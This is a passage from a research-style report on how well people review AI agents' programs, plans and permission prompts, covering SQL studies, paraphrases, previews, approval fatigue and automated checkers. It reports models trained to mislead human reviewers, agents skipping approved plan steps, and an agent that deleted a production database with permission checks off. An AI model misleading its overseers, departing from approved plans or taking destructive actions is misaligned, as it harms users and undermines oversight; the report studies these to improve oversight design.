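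Even so, misunderstanding the logic no longer always led to failure. Participants who misunderstood it still solved the task in 14 of 23 sessions in one group and 12 of 20 in the other, because the software had worked out the logic for them. This helps people get a smart home working, but it is a poor sign for oversight, since someone who accepts a correct rule without understanding it could accept a wrong one just as easily.

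### Checking SQL that a model wrote

SQL is a more favorable test of restricted languages, because many people read it for work. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023) gave 26 people, from novices to experienced users, queries that text-to-SQL models had got wrong. Participants repaired 55% of the queries with only a text editor, 56% with step-by-step explanations, 60% with diagrams of the query and 53% with a chatbot, and these differences were not significant (p = 0.82). Half of the participants ranked the explanations as most useful, so here too people's preferences did not match their performance. Across all four conditions, they repaired 73% of the easy queries but only 30% of the hard ones.

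Every query in the experiment was wrong, so it tested whether people could repair a query, which is harder than noticing that it is wrong. It did not measure how often people would approve a wrong query mixed in with correct ones. Ning and colleagues also excluded cases in which a participant moved on without changing the query, which were less than 10% of the total. Any false approvals would have been among those cases.

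Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, studied a task closer to ordinary work. They hired 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL and gave each 12 questions from BIRD. Ten wrote their own queries. The other ten used a commercial tool in which GPT-4o wrote a query that they could read, edit and run. The group with the tool took 31% less time per question but answered fewer correctly, 46% compared with 64%. The two groups produced correct answers at almost the same rate, 4.6 and 4.2 per hour.

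One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people with the tool submitted a query containing `'%Adam%'`, in which the percent signs stand for any other characters. This also matches authors with the surname Adams, so the query returned 39 instead of 21. More than half of the incorrect answers in both groups came from queries like this one, which ran normally and returned a plausible result.

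The experiment is good evidence that the tool saved time, but weak evidence that it lowered accuracy. With ten people in each group, the 18-point difference in accuracy could have arisen by chance (p = 0.08), and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 39 points to a gain of 2. In one session the tool timed out on 11 of the 12 questions, and without that session the difference shrinks to 14 points. Each participant received $100 regardless of how many answers they got right, so they had little reason to check carefully.

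The experiment also cannot show how often people catch a wrong query. Ipeirotis and Zheng had no record of the queries GPT-4o first wrote, so it is impossible to tell whether users fixed many errors, missed most of them or broke queries that had been correct. A newer model would probably write more of these queries correctly, which would raise the final accuracy even if people were no better at finding errors.

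Recordings of 11 participants thinking aloud suggest that people are poor judges of whether a query is right, even when they wrote it themselves. The participants checked tables and columns on nearly every question, whether or not they ended up with the right answer. Satisfied remarks didn't reliably indicate a correct answer either. Among people who wrote their own SQL, 65% of questions that drew a satisfied remark had correct answers, compared with 67% of the others. Among people who used the tool, the figures were 57% and 38%, but they come from only four people and the difference was not significant.

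### Why short programs are hard to review

Part of the reason is logical. A rule set for the robot is valid only if

every route that obeys the rules wins.

One losing route refutes this claim, but a reader can't establish it by finding winning routes, however many. The two rules in the example fit on two lines, but if the robot can move in four directions at each of 30 steps, there are 4³⁰ possible sequences of moves, or about a billion billion, before the walls and the rules exclude any. Siu and colleagues suspect that their participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A participant in the later study imagined that the robot wanted to get caught, which is a more promising method. Hurley and colleagues wonder whether lawyers or compliance officers, who look for loopholes for a living, would do better than experts in logic, but they did not test this.

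Rules can also combine to produce effects that can't be seen in any single rule. McCall and colleagues describe a home with two rules. One unlocks the door when the owner approaches, and the other turns off the security camera when the door unlocks. Each is reasonable by itself, but together they turn off the camera whenever the owner comes home. The researchers asked 273 smart-home users to pick which of four small programs contained a pattern like this, so guessing would score 25%. Only 37% found the chain of rules, although 58% had rated the pattern easy to understand. People did much better with patterns they could find by comparing the text of the rules. For example, 83% found the program in which different triggers led to the same action.

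A restricted language can remove some of this difficulty. In the calendar language, no line can trigger another, and the only link between lines is a label such as `m`, so a reader of the Priya program has no chains of triggers to trace. But the program's effects still depend on the calendar, and its text is the same whether or not the week includes a project review.

Omissions are even harder to find, because the reader has to think of something that isn't in the text. The check missing from Soteria's airline plan was one example. Siu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students of formal methods read specifications in Z, another logical notation. The students were right about the meaning of symbols 89% of the time, about logical implications 79% and about incomplete operations only 63%.

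McCall and colleagues also asked their participants to repair small programs that broke a stated goal. Some programs contained a faulty rule and others lacked a rule. The participants learned different amounts about the problem:

| Information about the problem | Repaired a faulty rule (three scenarios) | Supplied a missing rule (two scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule was faulty, or only that one was missing | 63–89% | 62% and 19% |
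| The same, plus the state of the home when the goal failed | 48–86% | 73% and 50% |
| A full record of the events that led to the failure | 48–82% | 57% and 20% |

The comparison between the columns is rough, because the scenarios differed and deleting a faulty rule is easier than writing a new one. The last column is more informative. Knowing the state of the home raised success in one scenario from 19% to 50%, while the full record of events, which contained more information, left it at 20%. People needed to be shown the situation that the program didn't cover. A reviewer of an agent's program has even less information than the participants in the first row, who knew that something was missing.

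A grammar can require programs to state some choices that they could otherwise leave out. Every `cancel` line in the calendar language must end in `notify_all` or `notify_none`, so a reviewer who sees `notify_none` knows that the people invited to the project review won't be notified. A Python call might omit the notification setting, and the reader would then have to know the default. Designers can require a word like this for any choice they foresee, though it makes programs longer, but not for a condition they haven't thought of, such as the check on whether a customer has flown.

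Familiar words may also encourage people to skim. Siu and colleagues describe experiments from the 1990s in which computer scientists trained in Z fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a specification referred to things in the real world. Years of experience predicted their accuracy better than their type of training did. A word like `cancel` makes the calendar language easy to start reading, but it may also lead a reviewer to assume the usual notices will be sent and miss `notify_none`.

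### The same action in two languages

None of these experiments showed reviewers the same agent action in both a restricted language and general code, so the central comparison is untested. The low scores cast doubt on claims that formal programs are readable, but they give no reason to prefer Python, because readers can also misunderstand its loops, libraries and defaults.

A fair test would need matched errors. For the Priya request, one group could see `attended_by` in the calendar language while the other saw this line of Python in place of the correct one:

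```python
    if PRIYA in event.attendees:
```

People who don't program would probably do better with the calendar language. Programmers might do equally well with both, since neither version shows that the week includes a project review. The Python should run in a sandbox that blocks the same effects as the grammar does, so the test compares only errors that a reader has to catch.

Such a test would have to count false approvals and false rejections separately. If 50 of 1,000 programs are wrong, a reviewer who approves them all is right 95% of the time but catches no errors. The proportion of wrong programs matters too. Half of the rule sets in the capture-the-flag study were invalid, whereas an agent's reviewer may see mostly correct programs and check less carefully as a result. Ipeirotis and Zheng propose planting wrong queries among those a model writes and measuring how many of the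 planted queries people catch. The same method would work for an agent's programs in either language.

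## Do paraphrases, examples and previews help people judge a program?

A reviewer may be able to judge a program without reading it. A system can describe the program in English, ask the reviewer about its results on a small example, or list the changes it would make, and any of these might reveal an error that people miss in the code. The results so far are mixed. In one study, people who saw only an English paraphrase approved more than half of the wrong programs. In another, people who had never used SQL judged outputs on tiny invented databases, and their combined judgments identified the right query as often as database experts had written it.

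### Approving a gloss

In *Did You Mean...?*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023) tested English paraphrases of programs, using requests from SMCalFlow, the dataset behind Microsoft's calendar assistant. In their system, DidYouMean, a parser gives each program a confidence score, and the program runs if the score is high. Otherwise, a second model turns the program back into an English request, and the program runs only if the user agrees that this paraphrase matches the original request.

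The main experiment used 100 programs with scores below 0.6, of which 67 were wrong. Three crowd workers compared each gloss with the request, without seeing the program, and the majority decided. The table compares this method with running every program and with a simple confidence threshold.

| What the system runs | Programs run | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 33 | 67 |
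| Programs above a confidence threshold | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Programs whose gloss reviewers accepted | 68 | 31 | 37 |
| A new translation of each accepted gloss | 68 | 40 | 28 |

The reviewers passed 31 of the 33 correct programs (94%) and 37 of the 67 wrong ones (55%). A rejection was strong evidence that a program was wrong, since 30 of the 32 rejected programs were. But an approval raised the chance that a program was correct only from 33% to 46%.

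The threshold let through fewer than half as many wrong programs as the reviewers did, but it also discarded 17 correct ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold breaks even, while the reviewers' approvals leave a net loss of six programs. When an agent can delete data or make payments, one wrong program could easily do more harm than several correct ones do good.

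The last row looks much better because the parser translated the accepted gloss instead of the user's own words, which may contain typos and unusual phrasing. This produced 40 correct programs, more than the 33 in the original sample, so at least seven came from better translation rather than better judgment. Translating the gloss also weakens the review, because the person approved a sentence describing one program and the system may then run a different one that nobody has reviewed.

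These figures probably don't carry over exactly to current agents. The sample contained only programs the parser had low confidence in. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme also appear to count a program as correct only if it matches a reference exactly, so some of the 37 may have been harmless variants. Finally, the crowd workers judged other people's requests, whereas a real user knows what they meant.

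Offering a choice of glosses helped even less. In a second study, annotators picked from a list of up to ten for each request. They rewrote seven requests by hand, and the parser's own prediction was right for 54 of the other 93. The annotators corrected five of its errors but replaced four correct programs with wrong ones. Many of their mistakes involved glosses that looked like paraphrases of each other but described slightly different programs. People who pick from a parser's top candidates, as Shin and colleagues had in mind, may have the same difficulty.

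### Glosses that leave out the difference

Some of the 37 false approvals may have been careless, but in other cases the gloss may have given the reviewer nothing to notice. DidYouMean's glossing model learned from pairs of programs and real requests, so it writes the kind of sentence that a user would. For the Priya program with `attended_by`, that might be:

"Cancel my meetings with Priya next week and tell her I'm travelling."

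This is an equally natural gloss for `only_with`. A reviewer would see almost the same words as in the request and approve, and the project review would disappear. The program had settled what "meetings with Priya" meant, but the gloss made it ambiguous again. A more natural gloss can be worse for review because everyday English leaves out distinctions that a program has to make.

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme acknowledge that different programs can get equivalent glosses and that the glossing model may invent content. Their model did not see the request, so it could not copy it. An agent that writes both the program and its description has the request in its context and can repeat it instead of describing the program. That would explain descriptions like the one in Meijer's example, which named two files when the program deleted `*.txt`.

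The alternative is to generate the paraphrase from the program by fixed rules. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced STEPS, a system that does this for SQL. STEPS parses the query into a tree and splits it into clauses. It translates each symbol in a clause by rule, so that `SELECT` becomes "Return", and joins the results into a sentence. It then puts the sentences in the order the database runs the clauses, which differs from the order in which people write them.

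The calendar language would need only a few such rules:

| In the program | In the gloss |
|---|---|
| `only_with Priya` | that only you and Priya attend |
| `attended_by Priya` | that Priya attends, whoever else is invited |
| `notify_none` | without notifying anyone |

The wrong program then becomes:

1. Find every meeting from 7 to 11 December 2026 that Priya attends, whoever else is invited.
2. Cancel all of these meetings without notifying anyone.
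3. Email Priya: "I am travelling next week, so I have cancelled our meetings."

The phrase "whoever else is invited" gives the user a chance to remember the project review. Rules do not guarantee this by themselves, since a designer could have translated both `only_with` and `attended_by` as "with Priya". A gloss g has to be true of the program z, and it also has to keep different programs apart:

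if g(z₁) = g(z₂), then z₁ and z₂ do the same thing

The designer of a small language can check once, for all programs, that programs with different logic get different descriptions. Leventidis, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2020) proved in *QueryVis* that no two SQL queries with different logic produce the same diagram. Fang, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *The Whole Truth and Nothing But the Truth*, used a grammar to keep a dialogue system's descriptions faithful to its programs. Nobody can give such a guarantee for descriptions that a model writes freely.

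Reading an accurate paraphrase of a program can involve some of the same difficulty as reading code. In a study by Siu and colleagues, participants judged robot rules no more accurately in English than in symbols. Even a developer can miss an error in a paraphrase. In a test of a successor to STEPS, its first author completed 100 database tasks and got five wrong through misunderstanding. One query looked for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database recorded it as "France". The paraphrase described the query accurately, but finding the error required knowing how the database recorded citizenship.

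### Explanations people can edit

Several systems combine a paraphrase with other aids. DIY, a system by Narechania, Fourney and colleagues, shows how the words of a question correspond to parts of the SQL, explains the query in steps and runs it on a small sample of the data. They observed 12 users but, as Tian and colleagues point out, did not report how many tasks the users completed. MISP, an earlier system, asks the user about uncertain parts of a query. STEPS lets the user correct any step of the explanation in English and then rewrites the matching part of the SQL.

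In the STEPS study, 24 people each used STEPS and two other systems, DIY and MISP. They correctly solved 86% of the tasks they completed with STEPS, compared with 68% with DIY and 57% with MISP. STEPS also reached 97.9% on a benchmark, but with a simulated user that found every error and described every correction perfectly.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SQLucid*, extended STEPS so that pointing at a word in the explanation highlights the matching data, and clicking on a step shows its intermediate result. Thirty people had ten minutes for eight tasks with each system:

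| Average per participant | MISP | DIY | SQLucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Completed correctly | 1.6 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| Completed incorrectly | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy on completed tasks | 56% | 67% | 85% |
| Confidence in the queries, out of 7 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.4 |

With SQLucid, people finished more tasks and submitted fewer wrong queries. The half who had never used SQL completed 5.4 tasks correctly on average, close to the 5.9 of the five participants who could write it fluently. This is good evidence that step-by-step explanations can make a formal language usable for people who don't know it.

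These results are weaker evidence that people became better at noticing errors. With MISP or DIY, someone who spots a mistake may have no way to fix it, so the scores reflect both detection and repair. The studies of STEPS and SQLucid also had no condition in which people worked directly on the SQL. Ning and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, did include one and found no significant benefit from any of the aids they tested. On easy queries, the aids slowed people down. Successful repairs took 32 seconds on average with direct editing, 56 with a DIY-style explanation, 79 with a diagram and 96 with a chatbot.

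In a smaller experiment with eight people, SQLucid's extra displays seem to have made participants faster and more confident without making them much more accurate. Participants got 81.6% of completed tasks right with the text explanation alone and 84.3% with highlighting and intermediate results added. They also finished 6.4 tasks instead of 4.9, and were most confident with everything switched on. On an approval screen, the speed could help, but the added confidence may lead reviewers to stop checking sooner.

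Diagrams have had similar results. Leventidis and colleagues gave 42 SQL users a two-to-three-minute tutorial and asked them to interpret queries. The users were 20% faster with QueryVis diagrams than with SQL text. They also made 21% fewer errors, but that difference could have arisen by chance (p = 0.15).

### Judging outputs instead of programs

In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) consider it unrealistic to expect non-experts to recognize a complex program from a paraphrase. Their method, APEL, instead asks non-experts which output is right for a given input.

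One example is a request for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A plausible but wrong query lists the first names of cat owners and the first names of dog owners, and returns the names on both lists. Few people would see the problem in the SQL. But in a database where Alice Jones has only a dog and Alice Smith has only a cat, the query returns "Alice", which is obviously wrong because neither student has both.

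APEL has to find such databases automatically. A language model writes many candidate programs, and each gets a probability p based on how often the model wrote it or an equivalent program. The software then generates random databases and looks for one on which the likely candidates disagree. Formally, it tries to find the input i with the greatest expected information gain:

IG(i) = H(p) − E[H(p′)]

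H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty about which program is right. The probabilities after the person's answer are p′, and E averages over the answers the person might give. The software also deletes records to make the database small enough to read.

For the Priya request, suppose that `only_with` has a probability of 0.7 and `attended_by` 0.3. An invented calendar with only one-to-one meetings would not distinguish the two programs, because both would cancel the same meetings. The system could instead show a calendar with a one-to-one and a group meeting, and ask, "Which of these two should go?"

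People sometimes answer wrongly, so APEL lowers the probability of programs that conflict with an answer but does not eliminate them. Zhong and colleagues initially assumed that people know the answer 70% of the time and otherwise guess. With two options, they would then be right 85% of the time. If the user picks only the one-to-one, the probability of `only_with` becomes

0.7 × 0.85 / (0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15) = 0.93

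If the user picks both meetings, the probability of `attended_by` rises from 0.3 to 0.71, and the system should probably ask again.

In the main test, 11 students with no SQL experience answered questions about 240 requests from the Spider benchmark. The databases they saw had about eight records on average. OpenAI's Codex alone ranked the right query first for 59% of the requests. With the students' answers, this rose to 75%, the same accuracy as the experts who had annotated the benchmark. No method of choosing among the candidate queries could have exceeded 88%, because none of the candidates was right for the other 12% of requests.

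Individual answers were right 72% of the time. The 75% result combines answers from two or three people per request, each answering about two questions, so a single user approving an agent's action would do worse. Some participants found the task boring, and a few questions required adding numbers like 170115 and 50456. Still, people can do what the method asks, and it exposed errors that experts had missed. For example, the expert's query for "Who is the youngest person?" returned one name even when several people shared the lowest age.

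APEL's approach suits programs that will run many times, such as a rule that cancels meetings whenever the user is travelling. Even if this week's calendar has no project review, running the rule on an invented one can show how it would treat a real one.

### Previews of real effects

For a single request, the user's actual calendar is usually the best example. A dry run carries out the program's lookups but only lists the changes it would make. For the wrong Priya program, the list might look like this:

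```
Would cancel    Tue  8 Dec  10:00   One-to-one       you, Priya
                Tue  8 Dec  14:00   Project review   9 people
                Fri 11 Dec  11:00   One-to-one       you, Priya
Would notify    no one
Would email     Priya
```

The user can object to the second line without knowing what `attended_by` means. The preview shows that there is a project review next week, which the user could not learn from the program or a faithful paraphrase of it.

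SMCalFlow programs already seem to have a convenient place for a preview. In an example that Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme reproduce, one operation with "Preflight" in its name prepares a change to a meeting, and another with "Commit" in its name applies it. A system could pause between the two.

The SQL studies are only indirect evidence for such previews, because their queries only read data. SQLucid's intermediate results are the closest parallel, and they helped with speed and confidence more than with accuracy. DIY ran queries on a small sample of the database, and some users were confused when the results differed from those for the full data, so Tian and colleagues had SQLucid run every step on the full database. This suggests that a preview of cancellations should cover the whole week.

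A preview can go out of date before the program runs. The system can prevent this by saving the list at approval and cancelling exactly those three events. But a dry run can't show what a later step will do if that depends on something that hasn't happened yet, such as Priya's reply to an email.

Omissions are also hard to spot in a preview, because if the program misses one of Priya's meetings, the list is just one line shorter. A better preview would also list near misses, such as "Not cancelled: Project review, which Priya attends". Alternative readings of the request would supply these, applying APEL's principle to real data. Long lists are harder to check, since reviewers are unlikely to read 400 deletions one by one. If a model summarizes the deletions, the reviewer again has to trust the model's description.

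Python agents can also have previews if a sandbox replaces the functions that send or delete with versions that only record the call, but the sandbox's builder might overlook a function that has effects. A restricted language makes it easier to be sure the preview is complete, because its designer can write a dry-run version of every operation that has effects.

### When approval becomes the training signal

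Developers may want to train agents on the approvals they collect. An agent could then win more approvals by writing better programs, but also by making mistakes that are harder to notice.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) became the standard example of this risk. The researchers trained two models with about 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. Collecting real approvals during training was too expensive, so they used substitutes. They rewarded the programming model if its program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that reviewers mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

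After the model was trained, the reviewers approved its programs 14 percentage points more often, although correctness barely improved. They approved wrong programs 18 points more often, and wrong answers about the stories 24 points more often. The trained model's programs were less readable and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. The reviewers had ten minutes per program and could run it, so they had more information than someone who sees only a gloss.

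The evidence has since become much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found what they consider major bugs in the training setup. One bug cut the stories so short that the model usually couldn't have found the answer, so persuasion was the main way to earn a reward. When they corrected one of the question-answering experiments, they found no support for the original claim. They did not repeat the programming experiment or the tests with human reviewers, so the result most relevant to agents is doubtful but not refuted. They also accept that training on human feedback can in principle reward misleading people.

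DidYouMean's figures show how the problem could arise without any intent to deceive. Suppose a developer trains a model on the 68 programs whose glosses reviewers accepted. Of these, 37 are wrong, so the training data would include 37 programs with errors that reviewers missed.

If the model also writes the paraphrase, training can raise the approval rate by changing the paraphrase without changing the program. A paraphrase generated by fixed rules, or a preview computed by the interpreter, prevents this. The model could still learn to make errors that people overlook in an accurate display, such as a `notify_none` that should have been `notify_all`. A rising approval rate would not reveal these errors, so the developer would have to check a sample of approved programs against what the users had wanted.

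## What happens to review when approvals are frequent?

In most of the experiments described so far, people knew their task was to judge programs. Someone using an agent is usually trying to get other work done, and the agent may ask for approval dozens of times in a session. Under those conditions, people approve almost everything, including most of the commands they should stop. A restricted language makes it easier to ask less often, but little evidence suggests that fewer prompts alone make people more careful.

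### Fifty prompts into a session

The largest set of figures concerns Claude Code, which for a long time asked users for permission before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. This doesn't prove that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless.

To measure how often people miss dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a language model classifier judges commands instead of the user, blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers stopped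 only six commands that the classifier missed, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

Testers stopped about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been working faster from the start.

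The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where losing a file would not have mattered to them. Developers may be more careful with their own code. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, since the article announced that auto mode would become the default on most plans. But even if developers working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

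### Why attention runs out

People treated security warnings much the same way long before agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) summarizes research that found that few people read or understand the permission screens shown when they install an app, and that people tend to accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. One explanation is habituation, in which people stop reading a prompt because approving it has always been safe.

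A single success may be enough to make people less vigilant. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a hidden defect. People caught the defect in 12 of 24 cases when the agent's code had visibly failed on the previous task, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. These numbers are small, and the participants were reviewing finished code rather than approving actions.

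Another explanation is that people ration their effort. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees weighed the burden of following a rule against the benefit, and complied only up to a point. On this account, clicking through the fiftieth prompt without reading it is a fairly reasonable decision, because reading takes effort every time and nearly every command is harmless. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) gave similar reasons. One described almost abandoning review under pressure to deliver, and another felt that following an agent too closely defeats the purpose of having one.

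Either habituation or the effort of reviewing could explain a fall in the detection rate from 17% to 5%, but the two call for different designs. Changing how prompts look might reduce habituation, but it would not give people more time or patience. If effort is the main problem, an organization should follow the recommendation of Beautement and colleagues and draw on people's willingness to comply only where compliance matters most.

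### Do people review plans more carefully?

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This difference favors fewer, larger review points, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review as one way to relieve the strain on action-by-action approval. For the Priya request, the user would make one decision about three lines instead of one about each tool call.

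But the rejection rate doesn't measure what share of faulty plans developers catch. Anthropic planted no faulty plans, so its figures don't show how many of the accepted 61% were wrong. The comparison with single commands is also uneven, because developers tend to ask for plans when a task is large or unfamiliar, and agents are more likely to misjudge such tasks.

People also push back on plans for reasons that have little to do with errors. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) had 16 developers plan new features for an unfamiliar application. The developers made 54 separate comments or requests while using the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Only seven corrected or added a software requirement, while 12 were about how the plan was presented and 11 asked for clarification.

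*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) comes closest to measuring how often people catch flawed plans. An agent running on GPT-3.5, an old model, wrote plans for six everyday tasks, and 248 people said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. Experts had judged three of the plans flawed. Across the study's four conditions, 75% to 97% of participants correctly trusted the sound plans, but only 3% to 27% correctly distrusted the flawed ones.

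Some of that trust was reasonable, since one of the "flawed" plans led to the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs. The clearest test was a request for two currency transactions. The plan put both into one step, so the agent carried out only one, and every fully automatic run failed. In the two conditions where people could not edit this plan, 11% and 20% distrusted it. Editing improved this plan slightly on average, but it made all three of the sound plans worse.

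A better layout may not solve the problem either. Felder and colleagues' system, Waypoint, lists a plan's assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria separately so that developers can challenge each one. Developers spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising these plans, compared with 8.2 minutes for ordinary ones, and were more willing to let the agent carry them out. However, they did not score significantly better on a comprehension quiz. With only 16 people and three questions, the quiz could easily have missed a modest improvement, but it is worrying at an oversight point if developers become more willing to let the agent proceed without understanding the plan better.

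Merging approvals also makes each one longer. Six of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed said they skimmed plans or cut the review short, and one would read at most a page. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues also found that people reading long records of an agent's actions felt overwhelmed and missed errors.

### Plans that don't bind the agent

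The plans in these studies were in prose, and an agent can depart from a prose plan after someone approves it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared stated plans with recorded actions in 2,646 real coding sessions. On average, agents never carried out 27.7% of their stated steps. Many of those steps were passing remarks that nobody had formally approved, so Waypoint is the more direct test. There, agents failed to follow 7 of the 18 commitments developers added to ordinary plans and 2 of the 33 they added to structured plans.

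A deterministic interpreter, such as the one in SPA, removes this problem. A program also contains details that a prose plan can leave out. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level argument. A program in the calendar language would show whether the agent had chosen `only_with` or `attended_by`, though it would also give the reviewer more to read. The rejection rate for programs could therefore be higher or lower than the 39% rate for prose plans.

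### A readable plan and a deleted database

A formal plan offers no protection if nobody reads it. Terraform is a restricted language for describing cloud infrastructure. Its `plan` command lists what would be created, changed or deleted, and its `apply` command makes the changes. In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs a platform for data courses, had Claude Code use Terraform to add a new website to the platform's existing setup.

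In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev recounts that the file where Terraform records what already exists was still on an old computer, so Terraform planned to build everything again. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls seeing about a hundred new resources in the plan instead of five or six. But the agent was running with permission checks switched off, and it had begun to apply the plan before he could stop it.

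The agent then started deleting the duplicates, and Grigorev gave it an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current record with one describing the live platform. When some duplicates were hard to delete, the agent proposed running `terraform destroy`, and Grigorev let it, believing that the command would delete only the duplicates. It deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. Amazon restored the data a day later from a copy that Grigorev could not see.

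The number of resources in the first plan was enough to reveal the mistake. Terraform normally lists what `destroy` will delete and waits for confirmation, but Grigorev's timeline describes an "auto-approve command", which skips the wait. The agent also changed the meaning of `destroy` when it replaced the file, much as the meaning of `m` changes when Priya books another meeting.

This is one incident, and it doesn't show that frequent prompts caused the harm. But switching off approvals is an obvious response to too many of them, and so is writing permission rules that let whole interpreters run without approval. Grigorev now reads every plan and runs the commands himself. He has also turned on deletion protection for the database, which helps even when nobody reads the plan.

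### Sending people fewer programs

With a restricted language, a checker can pass routine programs and send only the rest to people for review. Quasar, the research language with Python's syntax, also batches its approvals. For the calendar, a rule might pass any program that cancels only one-to-one meetings and emails only the people in them. A dry run of the `only_with` program would satisfy this rule, but the `attended_by` program also cancels a meeting of nine people, so the user would get a question about that meeting.

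This makes the agent safer only if people review the remaining programs well. If the checker sends a share c of dangerous programs to a person, who stops a share d of those, then the share of dangerous programs that run is

1 − c × d

When a person reviews everything, c is 1. A checker that sometimes passes a dangerous program lowers c, so d has to rise to make up for it.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found no such rise. In the study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

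| Who decided when to ask | Prompts per person | Approval of overreaching actions, when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the system asked about every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| A language model | 10.0 | 46% |
| Rules that the participants wrote | 10.9 | 67% |

In the second group, seven of the ten prompts were about overreaching actions, and people still approved nearly half. The third group's rules determined which actions they saw, so that comparison is rougher. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, and they chose "ask" 81% of the time, which postponed the decision. Eighteen actions are too few to test what happens after 50 prompts, and some people may have wanted the lounge pass. Still, the study gives no reason to expect that people will read prompts more carefully just because there are fewer.

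The information in an approval prompt seems to matter more. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 people to review 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one unsafe request, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send `report.csv`, which it had filled with raw invoice rows several steps earlier. Overall, people approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw a short description, 43% when they saw the exact arguments, and 33% when they also saw the user's original instructions and a full log. They approved 24% when the prompt also stated the combined effect of the steps, though the drop from 33% could be due to chance.

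The median decision took 33 seconds with the better display and 16 seconds with the short description. At those speeds, 1,000 short prompts would take about four and a half hours to review, while 50 detailed ones would take less than half an hour. The checker may help human reviewers mainly by reducing the number of prompts enough to give them time to read detailed ones.

The next table applies the formula to an invented case with 1,000 programs, 10 of them dangerous. The checker flags 50, including 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. The detection rates come from the Anthropic study and from the best display tested by Hossain and colleagues, so the results are only illustrative.

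| Arrangement | Programs a person reviews | Dangerous programs that run |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews everything and stops 13.6% of dangerous programs | 1,000 | 8.6 |
| The person reviews flagged programs and still stops 13.6% | 50 | 8.8 |
| The person reviews flagged programs and stops 76% | 50 | 3.2 |
| The checker blocks the nine itself and sends the other 41 | 41 | 1.0 |

### What the checker has to get right

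The last row shows why a checker should block a program that clearly breaks a rule instead of asking a tired person about it. People should decide the cases that depend on what the user wants, so the checker needs a third verdict for cases it can't settle. Hossain and colleagues' monitor returns "unknown" when its record of where data came from is incomplete, so that missing evidence doesn't count as a sign of safety.

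Nobody reviews the programs a checker passes, so the checker must identify their effects correctly. Yan also tested a language model that used tools' names and descriptions to sort them by consequence. In a simulation where users had banned a type of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools of that type. The designer of a small language can avoid this kind of error by labeling the effects of each operation by hand.

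Judging what the user has agreed to is harder. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic account of the classifier, reports that it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A formal checker can't determine whether the user consented either. The calendar rule would pass a program that cancels this coming week's one-to-ones even if the user meant the week after next. "Routine" should therefore cover only programs whose mistakes the user can notice and easily reverse.

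The checker also has to keep track of earlier programs. Otherwise an agent could cancel 20 meetings through 20 programs that each look routine, or send out a file when the checker has no record of what went into it.

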